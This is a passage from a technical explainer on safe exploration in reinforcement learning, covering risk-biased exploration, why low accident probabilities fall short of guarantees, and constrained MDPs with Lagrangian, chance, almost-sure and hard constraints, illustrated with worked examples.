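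An accident that happens every time also counts as perfectly controllable once the agent has learned to expect it. In the cliff world from the first section, the first few falls produce large prediction errors, which lower the controllability of the step over the edge. If the agent kept falling until its prediction was accurate, the error would shrink towards zero and the controllability would rise again. Only the low action value would then keep the agent away from the edge.

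### A slippery grid and a helicopter

Gehring and Precup first tried the method on an 18 by 18 grid with several slippery patches. An ordinary move gives a reward of −1. A move from a slippery cell gives a random reward between −12 and 10, which also averages −1. Even once the agent's values are accurate, its predictions for moves from slippery cells are off by about 5.5 points on average, while those for the rest of the grid are nearly right.

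Over 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each, the agent identified the patches correctly, learned faster than ordinary Sarsa, and had less variable returns. Intermediate values of $w$ gave the most stable value estimates. Nothing in the grid can destroy the agent, though, so the experiment measures how steadily the agent learns, not how many accidents it avoids.

The helicopter task is closer to a real safety problem. The agent must keep a simulated helicopter hovering over a point in random winds. Twelve numbers describe the helicopter's position and motion. Gehring and Precup limited each of its four controls to four settings, which gives 256 possible actions. An episode ends early if the helicopter crashes or drifts away. Gehring and Precup ran each version 50 times and measured how long the helicopter stayed in the air. Both versions that used controllability learned to fly significantly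 longer than the version with $w = 0$, even though they had tuned the other settings for $w = 0$.

They explain the improvement by the nature of the task, since a single bad action can cause a crash while staying in the air takes many good ones. Caution also has little downside here, because the helicopter can reach the same situation again in many ways. If the agent passes up an unfamiliar action, it can try it later, and in the meantime it keeps flying and learning.

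With $w = 50$, the agent improved very quickly at first but then settled on a worse policy. The learning rates, 0.02 for the values and 0.002 for controllability, may explain why. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent keeps separate entries for each action, all starting at zero. If an action turns out 100 points worse than predicted, its value falls by 2 and its weighted controllability falls by 10, so its total score is −12. If it turns out 100 points better, its value rises by 2 but its weighted controllability still falls by 10, so its score is −8. The agent then ranks this good action below an untried one, whose score is still zero. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering $w$ gradually, so that the agent is cautious early on and relies more on its values later.

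The same signal can also serve the opposite purpose, because a large error means that the agent has something left to learn. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) directs exploration towards such errors. Gehring and Precup acknowledge that a designer who tolerates more risk could reverse their preference.

A bias can also make a constrained agent explore more. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a learner that is so cautious it explores too little. It uses a separate policy, only for collecting data, that shifts towards actions that might have a high reward. This policy also estimates their cost optimistically, and whether it steers towards lower cost depends on whether that estimate is within the safety limit. The constraint still applies to the policy the agent is learning.

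### Learning about danger takes accidents

García and Fernández's main objection to risk-directed exploration is that the agent must learn the risk values before they can protect it. Law's fixed model avoids this problem only because someone supplies the right probabilities in advance.

García and Fernández measured how long this learning can take when they compared their teacher-based method with one by Geibel and Wysotzki. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent learns the probability that a state will lead to failure and subtracts it from a weighted value. This changes what the agent maximises, so it is not a pure exploration bias, but the agent has to learn its risk measure in the same way. In a helicopter task, the more cautious versions needed about 3,000 episodes to learn the risk, and crashes became much rarer only after that. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the most cautious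 version needed about 6,000 episodes. In a business simulator, the companies went bankrupt too rarely for the agent to learn the risk.

### Starting with what someone else knows

Prior knowledge can bias exploration before the first accident. The designer can set low initial values for actions known to be dangerous, as in the previous section, or derive the initial values from demonstrations. In a method by Driessens and Džeroski, described in García and Fernández's survey, a person performs the task a few times, the agent estimates action values from the recordings, and softmax exploration starts from those estimates. The agent then tends to explore near what the person did.

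A teacher can keep influencing the agent during training. In a system by Kuhlmann and colleagues, the teacher is a set of rules that raise or lower an action's value by a fixed amount, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Gehring and Precup use the same kind of sum, but the adjustment in Kuhlmann's system comes from a person's knowledge and works from the first step. In Thomaz and Breazeal's system, the agent pauses for 1.5 seconds before each action so that a person can suggest what to do.

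García and Fernández's own method uses both demonstrations and advice. The teacher is a simple controller that is safe but not very good. The agent first learns to copy it by storing states with the teacher's actions and repeating the action from the most similar stored state. When the agent only recorded the teacher flying the helicopter, the copy still crashed constantly after 100 episodes and 600,000 stored examples, because small errors added up and carried the helicopter into states that the teacher had never visited. The copy became safe when the agent practised, with the teacher taking over in any unfamiliar state and the agent storing the teacher's actions there.

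The agent then tries to improve on the teacher by adding small random changes, of size $\sigma$, to its actions. García and Fernández tested this on a simulated car that had to park without hitting a wall or an obstacle, and counted collisions over 500 attempts. With $\sigma = 0.0009$, the car had no collisions, but it parked little better than the teacher. With $\sigma = 0.09$, it found a shorter way into the garage and scored about 6.1 points per attempt, compared with the teacher's 4.75, but it also had 78.8 collisions on average, about one in every six attempts. With $\sigma = 0.9$, it had many more collisions and scored lower.

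Turning exploration off ($\sigma = 0$) did not always prevent collisions either. The car's steering was already slightly random, and García and Fernández tripled that randomness after the agent finished copying the teacher. With $\sigma = 0$, the car then hit the wall repeatedly because the steering errors took it outside the region where its copied behaviour was safe.

The result also depends on how good the initial policy is. When García and Fernández started the helicopter with a policy that crashed occasionally, it crashed more often during training than with a safe initial policy, but still learned to fly almost as well as possible. When they started it with a policy that crashed in nearly every episode, it improved somewhat and then stopped improving well short of that level.

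## Why does a lower chance of an unsafe action not amount to a guarantee?

García and Fernández's parking car had fewer collisions when its random changes were smaller, and Law's most cautious agent rarely fell on any given step. A guarantee is stronger because it sets a limit on accidents, such as a 1% chance over the whole of training, and gives reason to believe the agent will stay within it. An exploration bias can fall short of this because small probabilities add up, reward can outweigh risk, the agent must first learn what is risky, and its risk measure may not match actual harm. Each problem can occur without the others, so solving one does not produce a guarantee.

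### Small probabilities accumulate

Under softmax every action keeps a positive probability, and under epsilon-greedy every action gets a share of the random moves. If an agent takes an unsafe action with probability $q$ on each visit to a state, the probability that it takes the action at least once in $n$ visits is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

In the two-action example from the previous section, an agent with $p = 0.8$ chose the risky action 0.37% of the time. Suppose one such action in ten causes an accident.

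| Visits | Chance of at least one risky action | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 31% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.5% |

Making the risky action ten times rarer only moves each figure down one row. The agent may learn from an accident to avoid the action more strongly, but this doesn't change the last column, which gives the chance of the first accident.

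The designer could reduce exploration over time. Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent with four actions sets $\epsilon = 0.1/n$ on its $n$th visit to a state, so that it takes one particular unsafe action with probability $0.025/n$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so an agent that keeps returning to the state will take the unsafe action infinitely often. With $\epsilon = 0.1/n^2$ they add up to only 0.041, so the chance that the agent ever takes the unsafe action is at most 4.1%. But the same limit applies to every other action that currently looks worse than the greedy one, so if one of them is the best action, the agent will probably never find out. The convergence proofs for Sarsa and Q-learning also no longer apply, because they require the agent to try every action infinitely often.

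### Reward can outweigh the risk

In Law's rule, the risky action draws level with the safe one when its value reaches

$$Q_{\text{risky}} = Q_{\text{safe}} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(\text{Risk}_{\text{risky}} - \text{Risk}_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the weight on each unit of risk. With $p = 0.8$ the weight is 4, which gives the break-even value of 2.1 from the previous section. If the unsafe action has a value of 3, the agent chooses it 97% of the time. Raising $p$ to 0.9 increases the break-even value to 4.1, and raising it to 0.99 increases it to 40.1, but for any $p$ below 1, a high enough value still outweighs the risk.

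If no return in the task can exceed 1, a correct estimate never reaches 2.1, but this protection depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but raises the two values to 5 and 7. The risks stay at 0.2 and 0.6 because Law's formula divides each reward by the largest one available. At the same temperature and $p$, the chance of choosing the risky action rises from 0.37% to 83%. A rule that forbids any action with a risk above 0.5 would still exclude the risky action.

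Wrong estimates can have the same effect as large rewards. Some exploration methods assume that unknown states are as valuable as possible so that the agent will visit them. García and Fernández warn in their survey that this optimism can make exploration unsafe, since unknown states may be dangerous.

Law considers it a strength of the method that the agent can still become optimal in the limit when $p$ is below 1. This is possible only because enough evidence of high value can outweigh any risk score, so the score cannot completely rule out any action.

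### The agent has to learn the risk first

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), Geibel and Wysotzki define the risk of a policy as the probability that it leads to an *error state*, one that is undesirable or dangerous to enter. An agent can learn this probability from a cost signal of 0 or 1 by moving its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new result.

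In the cliff world, stepping over the edge has a true risk of 1. If the estimate starts at 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$, it rises to 0.1 after one fall and 0.19 after two. It passes 0.5 after seven falls and 0.9 after 22. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for each of the ten edge cells needs 70 falls to bring all ten estimates above 0.5. A neural network can apply what it learns in one cell to similar cells, so it may need fewer falls, but it still needs some to learn from.

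Starting every estimate at 1 doesn't solve the problem. All untried actions then carry the same penalty, which cancels out in softmax, so the estimates still don't help the agent choose its first action. Once the agent has taken an action safely, that action looks slightly safer than the rest, and the agent tends to repeat it whether or not better ones exist.

García and Fernández conclude that some prior knowledge is necessary. The "Heaven or Hell" world from the first section supports this conclusion. If an agent takes the first action with probability $x$, it ends up in Hell with probability $x$ when that action leads there and $1-x$ when the other one does. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. Learning from experience cannot lower that risk, because the agent has no experience yet.

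A bias that steers the agent away from a risky action also slows its learning about the risk. At a probability of 0.37%, the agent tries the action about four times in 1,000 visits. If one trial in ten causes an accident, there is about a two-in-three chance that all four trials pass without one. An agent that estimates risk by counting accidents would then put the risk at zero and choose the action more often until an accident corrects the estimate. The agent would need about 3,000 trials without an accident to establish with 95% confidence that the action causes one less than once in a thousand trials.

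### The measure may not track harm

Even an accurate risk measure can lead the agent towards accidents if it measures the wrong thing. Many methods use the variance of the return, on the assumption that unpredictable results are dangerous. Geibel and Wysotzki built a grid world where this fails, with several error states and two goals, one beside the error states and one in a safer area. With probability 0.21, a move goes in one of the three unintended directions. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0, including entering an error state, which ends the episode.

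García and Fernández reproduce this example in their survey and report that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Let $\rho$ be the probability that an episode ends in an error state. The return is then 0 with probability $\rho$ and 1 otherwise, so its variance is

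$$\text{Var}(G) = \rho\,(1-\rho)$$

If reaching a goal gives a return of 1 and failing gives 0, a policy that fails 10% of the time and a policy that fails 90% of the time both have a variance of 0.09. A policy that always fails has a variance of zero. If an agent maximises the expected return minus $k$ times the variance, a policy that reaches the goal 90% of the time scores $0.9 - 0.09k$, while certain failure scores 0. For any $k$ above 10, the agent chooses certain failure. Ranking these policies by their worst return doesn't help either, since it is 0 for all of them.

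A designer could give the grid world's error states a large negative reward. The return would then reflect the harm, but variance would still be a poor measure of it. An action that wins or loses 1 point with equal probability has a variance of 1, almost exactly the same as an action that loses 100 points once in 10,000 trials and nothing otherwise. García and Fernández object that variance can understate rare but severe events, and that it counts unexpectedly good results as risk.

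Geibel and Wysotzki also applied their method to a tank that supplies a chemical plant and has an unpredictable inflow. The controller must keep the outflow steady while keeping the tank within its operating limits. Holding the outflow constant gives a reward with no variance, but it does not account for the tank's level.

Other measures can miss harm that has no effect on the reward. In one of Leike and colleagues' test worlds, an agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never move it again. The designers want the agent to take the longer route, which leaves the box movable, but both routes give a reward of −1 per step and 50 at the goal. Each move has only one possible result, so the entropy in Law's formula is always zero. Until the goal is within reach, the reward term is also the same for every move. Pushing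 the box into the corner therefore gets the same risk score as any other move at that point, and giving risk more weight makes no difference.

The probability of entering an error state is a better measure because it refers directly to the events the designer wants to prevent. It works only if the designer lists those events correctly. In the box world, the designer would have to declare in advance that a box in a corner is an error state.

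### How a bias can yield a bound

Despite these objections, small probabilities can support some guarantees. If the chance of an unsafe action is at most $\delta$ on every step, then the chance of at least one unsafe action in $T$ steps is at most $T\delta$, even when the steps depend on one another. Keeping this bound at or below 1% over a million steps requires a $\delta$ of at most one in a hundred million.

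Softmax can reach such low probabilities with a modest weight on risk. Suppose the risk measure $\rho$ is 1 for every unsafe action and 0 for every safe one, and every state has at least one safe action $c$. Suppose also that no two value estimates ever differ by more than $B$. For an agent that subtracts $w\rho$ from its values, the probability of an unsafe action $u$ is then at most

$$b(u \mid s) \;\le\; \frac{b(u \mid s)}{b(c \mid s)} \;=\; \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,u)-Q(s,c)-w}{\tau}\right) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(\frac{B-w}{\tau}\right)$$

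If each state has at most $k$ unsafe actions, the chance of taking any of them in $T$ steps stays below a limit $\eta$ when

$$w \;\ge\; B + \tau \,\ln\frac{kT}{\eta}$$

Suppose moves in a grid always go as intended, value estimates stay between −1 and 1, and at most three of the four moves are unsafe, so $B = 2$ and $k = 3$. At Law's temperature of 0.05, a weight of 3 keeps the total chance of an unsafe move below 1% over a million steps. The chance at each step falls exponentially as the weight rises, so its accumulation over many steps is no longer a serious obstacle.

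This bound requires knowledge that an ordinary risk-directed agent lacks. The designer must know the range of the value estimates. If rewards ten times as large raise $B$ to 20, a weight of 3 gives no bound, and the designer needs a weight of about 21. The designer must also know from the first step which actions are unsafe, including those that make an accident unavoidable later. A car travelling too fast to stop before a wall has no safe action left, so the measure must mark the earlier decision to accelerate as unsafe. Any chance that the measure is wrong adds to the bound. If there is a 5% chance that it misses an unsafe action that the agent will meet, the designer can promise only that the overall chance of an unsafe action is at most 6%.

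A designer who has this knowledge and chooses the weight to meet a limit is enforcing a constraint. The limit sets how many violations are acceptable and rules out every behaviour policy that exceeds it. If the value estimates spread further than expected, the designer must raise the weight to stay within the limit, whereas an agent with a plain bias would keep the old weight. The constraint applies only to the behaviour policy, so the greedy policy that the agent learns may still prefer an unsafe action once the risk term is removed.

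With a correct measure, the designer can also set the probability of every unsafe action to zero. The method is then an action filter, and the size of the rewards no longer matters. García and Fernández's teacher-based method uses an all-or-nothing risk measure, which is 0 in known states and 1 in unknown ones. They define the agent's copied policy as safe if, starting from any known state, it leads only to known states that are not error states. Their argument assumes that the known region contains no error states and that the copied policy never leaves it. The parking car's random steering errors violated the second assumption.

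The same risk measure can also serve as a constraint instead of as part of the objective. Geibel and Wysotzki look for a good policy whose probability of entering an error state stays below a threshold set by the user. An earlier algorithm by Geibel, as Law describes it, first gives value no weight and learns a policy with nearly the lowest possible risk. It then raises the weight on value in small steps until the number of states that meet the threshold begins to fall. The threshold therefore determines the weight, but the agent must still learn its risk estimates, so the risk is not guaranteed to stay below the threshold in the first episodes.

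### When a bias is enough

A designer does not always need a guarantee. In the example above, the agent causes an average of 0.37 accidents in 1,000 visits. If each accident breaks a gripper worth 20 euros, the expected loss is about 7 euros, and a bias that halves the accident rate saves about half of that. The average loss is what matters here, and a bias can lower it without bounding the worst case. But if an accident destroys a robot worth 100,000 euros, the same accident rate gives a 31% chance of losing the robot and ending the training.

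Almost any accident does little harm when an agent trains in a simulator. García and Fernández note that if only the final policy has to be safe, the choice of exploration strategy matters little for safety. A 2009 helicopter contest, for instance, scored agents only after they had finished learning. The winning entry started from several neural networks that copied error-free teachers. This biased the search towards good policies without forbidding crashes in training, which was enough for the contest.

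The final policy then has to work outside the simulator. García and Fernández warn that heavy optimisation tends to exploit a simulator's simplifications, so what an agent learns there often doesn't work on a real robot.

When accidents during training matter, García and Fernández suggest combining biased exploration with a rule for handing control to a teacher. The teacher would take over whenever the agent enters an unfamiliar state or the estimated risk passes a threshold. In other states, risk-directed exploration would make the agent less likely to choose actions that bring it closer to danger, so the teacher would step in less often. They describe this combination as an open problem. Any guarantee would have to come from the handover rule and the teacher's competence.

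## What do the different kinds of constraint promise?

Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of two policies. Policy A earns an average of 10 points per episode and crashes in 30% of episodes. A crash ends the episode, and the average includes the lost deliveries. Policy B is slower, earns 4 points and never crashes. Without constraints, the robot chooses A. If the designer forbids crashes, only B is allowed. If the designer permits an average of 0.1 crashes per episode, the robot can earn more than B by sometimes using A.

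### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of the learning problem from the first section. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost and a limit $d$ on its expected total, or several costs with a limit for each:

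$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]$$

For the robot, the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and $d = 0.1$. If the robot chooses A with probability $p$ at the start of each episode and B otherwise, then on average it crashes $0.3p$ times per episode and earns $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$ points. Since $0.3p$ can be at most 0.1, the best mixture uses A a third of the time and earns 6 points. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not.

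Altman showed in 1999 that linear programming can find the best policy, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) notes. The unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the limit on cost becomes a linear inequality. The method requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent has to estimate.

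Many definitions discount the cost, including the one Wachi and colleagues use. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 230 counts as only 0.099, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step or later still meets a limit of 0.1.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price for exceeding it. The price per unit of cost is the *multiplier* $\lambda$, which cannot be negative:

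$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

To see how this relates to the constrained problem, take any policy and look for the $\lambda$ that makes $\mathcal{L}$ smallest. If the policy exceeds the limit, the term in brackets is positive, so raising $\lambda$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without end. If the policy keeps to the limit, the term is zero or negative, and $\mathcal{L}$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the return:

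$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \begin{cases} J_R(\pi) & \text{if } J_C(\pi) \le d \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy that maximises this expression is the best one within the limit.

Learning algorithms alternate between the policy and the multiplier. For a given $\lambda$, the agent solves an ordinary learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$, since $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. The algorithm then compares the resulting cost with the limit and adjusts the price:

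$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. While the cost exceeds its limit, the multiplier rises, which penalises unsafe behaviour more heavily. When the cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls, but never below zero. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which applies the method to teams of agents, describes this kind of rule as an idealised template, because practical algorithms use sampled estimates of the cost.

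For the robot, policy A scores $10 - 0.3\lambda$ and policy B scores 4. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, and after each episode we update it with step size $\eta = 10$ using the policy's expected cost. At first the robot uses A, whose expected cost exceeds the limit by 0.2, so $\lambda$ rises by 2 per episode. After ten updates it reaches 20 and the policies tie. If the robot chooses A in a tie, $\lambda$ rises to 22 and B becomes the better choice. B's expected cost is 0.1 below the limit, so two episodes with B bring $\lambda$ back to 20. From then on the robot repeats A, B, B, which averages 6 points and 0.1 crashes per episode.

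But if training stops at any point in this sequence, the robot is left with either A or B, not the mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen even in very simple tasks. In the paper's example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task.

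No fixed set of rewards reliably teaches the agent to do this. Suppose it earns one point per step at the base and a bonus per step in each region. If the bonuses differ, it ignores the region with the lower one. If both are below one point, it returns to the base every second step and spends too little time in the regions. If they are equal and above one point, it stays in one region forever. If both are exactly one point, all policies earn the same. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore give the policy the current multipliers as an input and keep updating them after training. Under their assumptions, the agent's long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability one.

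The sequence A, B, B also meets the limit only on average, because two episodes with B offset each episode with A. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier guarantees for such algorithms allow this cancellation, which they do not consider safe. If only the excess counts, the robot's total grows by 0.2 every three episodes for as long as it runs. Their algorithm keeps the total excess over $K$ episodes to roughly the order of $\sqrt{K}$, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves a similar result for an algorithm whose share of clearly unsafe episodes shrinks towards zero over time, though it cannot keep every episode safe.

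Another remedy, from *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023), is to avoid cancellation by drawing a policy at random with set probabilities instead of going through the policies in turn. If the robot draws A with probability 1/3 before each episode, every episode has an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and none breaks the limit, though the robot still crashes as often as before.

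With real learning algorithms, the multiplier can swing widely. The standard rule adds up past errors, so the multiplier can stay high after the cost has fallen. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) describe PID-Lagrangian, a widely used variant that also responds to the current error and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and uses a controller to reduce the swings.

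### How a multiplier differs from a fixed penalty

Setting the step size to zero in the same formula gives a fixed penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that such a penalty sets the trade-off between reward and cost but does not set the level of cost. The robot always uses A if the penalty for a crash is below 20 points and B if it is above 20. At exactly 20 it is indifferent, like the agent with the shortcut in the cliff world.

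Ramirez and colleagues also give a one-variable problem where a fixed penalty fails. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for an angle between 0° and 90° while keeping $\sin x$ to at most 0.5, so the answer is 30°. If the designer adds $\sin x$ to the objective with a weight below 1, the minimum is at 90°, which exceeds the limit. With a weight above 1, it is at 0°, which is stricter than necessary. No weight gives 30°, but a multiplier reaches it if the update rule damps the oscillations enough.

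Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. In one example, at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero. Searching for the right penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can solve the problem in one.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes it easier to hold designers to account. Lowering the robot's penalty from 25 points to 15 looks like routine tuning, even though it raises the crash rate from zero to 30%. Raising the permitted number of crashes from 0.1 to 0.3 openly relaxes the requirement. They still consider penalties reasonable for mere preferences and concede that a model can meet a constraint on its training data but break it on new data.

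### From averages to single steps

A limit on expected cost restricts only the average over episodes. If 99 episodes have zero cost and the hundredth has a cost of 1,000, the average is 10. When costs cannot be negative, an average of 10 allows at most one episode in a hundred to have a cost of 1,000 or more. Chen and Paternain (2024) point out in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can also break a safety rule in every episode and still meet the limit, as long as the breaches are small or few enough.

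Stricter constraints limit how often the cost is high, or forbid high costs. Let $C$ be the total cost of a 100-step episode and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$.

| Constraint | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 10$ | A cost of 1,000 in one episode in a hundred |
| Chance | $P(C > 10) \le 0.01$ | A cost of any size in one episode in a hundred |
| Almost sure | $P(C \le 10) = 1$ | The full cost of 10 in a single step |
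| Every step | $P(c_t \le 0.1) = 1$ for every $t$ | A cost of 0.1 at all 100 steps |

A policy that meets the every-step limit also meets the other three, and a policy that meets the almost-sure limit also meets the chance constraint and the limit on expected cost. The chance constraint is often meant to be stricter than the limit on expected cost, but neither implies the other. Suppose the limit is 10. A policy whose cost is 20 in half of all episodes and 0 in the rest meets the limit on expected cost, but it exceeds 10 half the time. A policy whose cost is 10 in 99 of every 100 episodes and 1,000 in the other meets the chance constraint, but its average cost is 19.9.

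When the limit on cost is zero and costs cannot be negative, all the conditions except the chance constraint are equivalent, because an average of zero is possible only if the cost is zero in practically every episode and at every step. The chance constraint would still permit a crash in one episode in a hundred, so the robot could use policy A in one episode in thirty. Under the other three conditions it must use policy B, and it earns 2 points less per episode than when 0.1 crashes were permitted. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring constraints to hold with probability one usually brings more safety and less reward.

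Chance constraints are also harder to work with. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains that a small error in the agent's model can change whether a policy is permitted. Suppose the cost limit is 10, and a policy's cost is always 10.1 but the model predicts 9.9. The error in the expected cost is only 0.2, but the predicted chance of exceeding the limit is zero when the true chance is 100%.

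Another difficulty with the chance constraint is that the agent's only feedback on it is whether each whole episode was safe. In Chen and Paternain's version of the Lagrangian method, with a 1% limit on unsafe episodes, one unsafe episode raises the multiplier as much as 99 safe ones lower it. They explain that estimates of how to improve the policy vary widely as a result, especially in long episodes.

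Limits that must hold at every step suit requirements such as a minimum distance from obstacles or a permitted voltage range. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) says their aim is to prevent any collision, even during learning, and that designers often enforce them with a separate safety filter.

### Which constraints imply or replace others

Wachi and colleagues compare seven constraint formulations and prove how they are related. In the simplest conversion, the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so a limit on expected visits to unsafe states becomes an ordinary limit on expected cost.

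A limit on expected visits can also stand in for a chance constraint. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

A policy with at most 0.1 expected unsafe steps per episode therefore stays safe throughout at least 90% of episodes. The delivery robot can crash only once per episode, so its expected number of crashes equals its probability of crashing, and a 10% chance constraint gives the same mixture as before. In other tasks, replacing the chance constraint with a limit on expected unsafe steps can be much too strict. Suppose a robot that enters a hazard always spends 20 steps there. The chance constraint lets it enter in 10% of episodes, but the limit of 0.1 expected unsafe steps lets it enter in only 0.5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe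 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cumulative constraint can imply the probabilistic one, although the two are not equivalent.

Chen and Paternain propose a compromise between the two. Their constraint counts runs of consecutive safe steps of a chosen length. It is the same as the limit on expected unsafe steps when runs are one step long, and the same as the chance constraint when they are as long as the episode. They prove that, for any run length, a suitable threshold guarantees the required probability that the whole episode is safe. Longer runs bring the constraint closer to the chance constraint but make learning noisier.

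Wachi and colleagues also convert an almost-sure limit on total cost into an almost-sure limit at every step, which they consider easier to handle. The threshold at each step is the remaining budget, so it changes over time. If the limit is 10 and the agent has already used 7, the next step may cost at most 3. An agent that follows this rule at every step never exceeds 10 in total. The proof requires costs that cannot be negative, since a later negative cost could otherwise make up for an earlier overrun.

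The agent must know its remaining budget to use this rule. Sootla and colleagues illustrate why with a robot that can cross a hazardous area by two intersecting routes, both within the budget. If the robot switches routes at the intersection, it may exceed the budget, depending on how long it has already spent in the hazard. The robot cannot tell from its position alone which route it has taken, so Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state.

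Wachi and colleagues convert a limit on *expected* total cost in a similar way. The thresholds then depend on how much cost the policy itself has accumulated on average up to each step, so a designer cannot simply set them in advance. The converted constraints still limit only averages. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks each action against a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and time. If the agent has 3 units of its cost budget left for 40 steps, an even split would allow 0.075 units per step, which prevents it from using the whole budget at once.

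### What a violation probability covers

A permitted violation probability of 1% can apply to a single step, a whole episode or all of training. The table shows how much the choice matters for 500 episodes of 100 steps each, if violations occur independently.

| The 1% limit applies to | Chance of a violation in one episode | Chance of at least one in 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | 63% | Almost 100% |
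| Each episode | 1% | 99.3% |
| The whole of training | At most 1% | At most 1% |

The 99.3% comes from $1 - 0.99^{500}$. To keep the chance of any violation in 500 episodes at 1%, the designer would have to lower the limit per episode to about 0.002%.

If violations are not independent across episodes, the chance of at least one in 500 episodes can be much lower. Suppose the only danger is a hidden fault that has a 1% chance of being present and, if present, causes a violation in every episode. The chance of at least one violation then stays at 1%, but if the fault is present, all 500 episodes are unsafe.

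Brunke and colleagues define probabilistic constraints so that each constraint must hold with a given probability at each step, while Chen and Paternain apply the probability to the safety of the whole episode. Moldovan and Abbeel apply it to whether the agent can still return to its starting point.

A probability can also describe the agent's uncertainty about its environment rather than chance within an episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, every policy the agent uses during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit with high probability. This probability covers all episodes together, but the limit applies only to each policy's average cost. If the probability is 99% and the limit is 0.1 crashes per episode, there is at most a 1% chance that any of the policies exceeds the limit. An agent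 that stays exactly at the limit still crashes about 50 times in 500 episodes.

García and Fernández describe a chance constraint of this kind:

$$P\big(\mathbb{E}[R] \ge \alpha\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Here $R$ is the return, $\alpha$ is the minimum acceptable expected return and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted probability that the expected return is below $\alpha$. In a known world, a policy's expected return is a fixed number, so it either reaches $\alpha$ or it doesn't. The probability is meaningful only if the agent is unsure how the world works and treats the expected return as uncertain. Even with $\varepsilon = 0$, the return of a single episode can fall below $\alpha$.

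### Two meanings of "hard"

García and Fernández call the requirement $\mathbb{E}[R] \ge \alpha$ a hard constraint because the agent may not break it, whatever it might gain by doing so. A policy that meets the constraint can still have accidents. If $\alpha$ is 5, the constraint permits policy A, which earns 10 points and crashes in 30% of episodes, and excludes policy B, which earns 4 points and never crashes.

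Later authors usually call a constraint hard if it allows no unsafe event at any step. Brunke and colleagues require a hard constraint to hold at all times. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a mobile robot, for which a limit on the number of crashes per episode is a soft constraint and a rule never to hit a pedestrian is a hard one. Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, classes constrained Markov decision processes as soft for the same reason. A limit on average return that García and Fernández call hard would therefore be soft in this later sense.

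Some authors combine the two meanings. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) uses "hard safety chance constraints" for strict limits on the probability of reaching unsafe states, which still allow some unsafe events.

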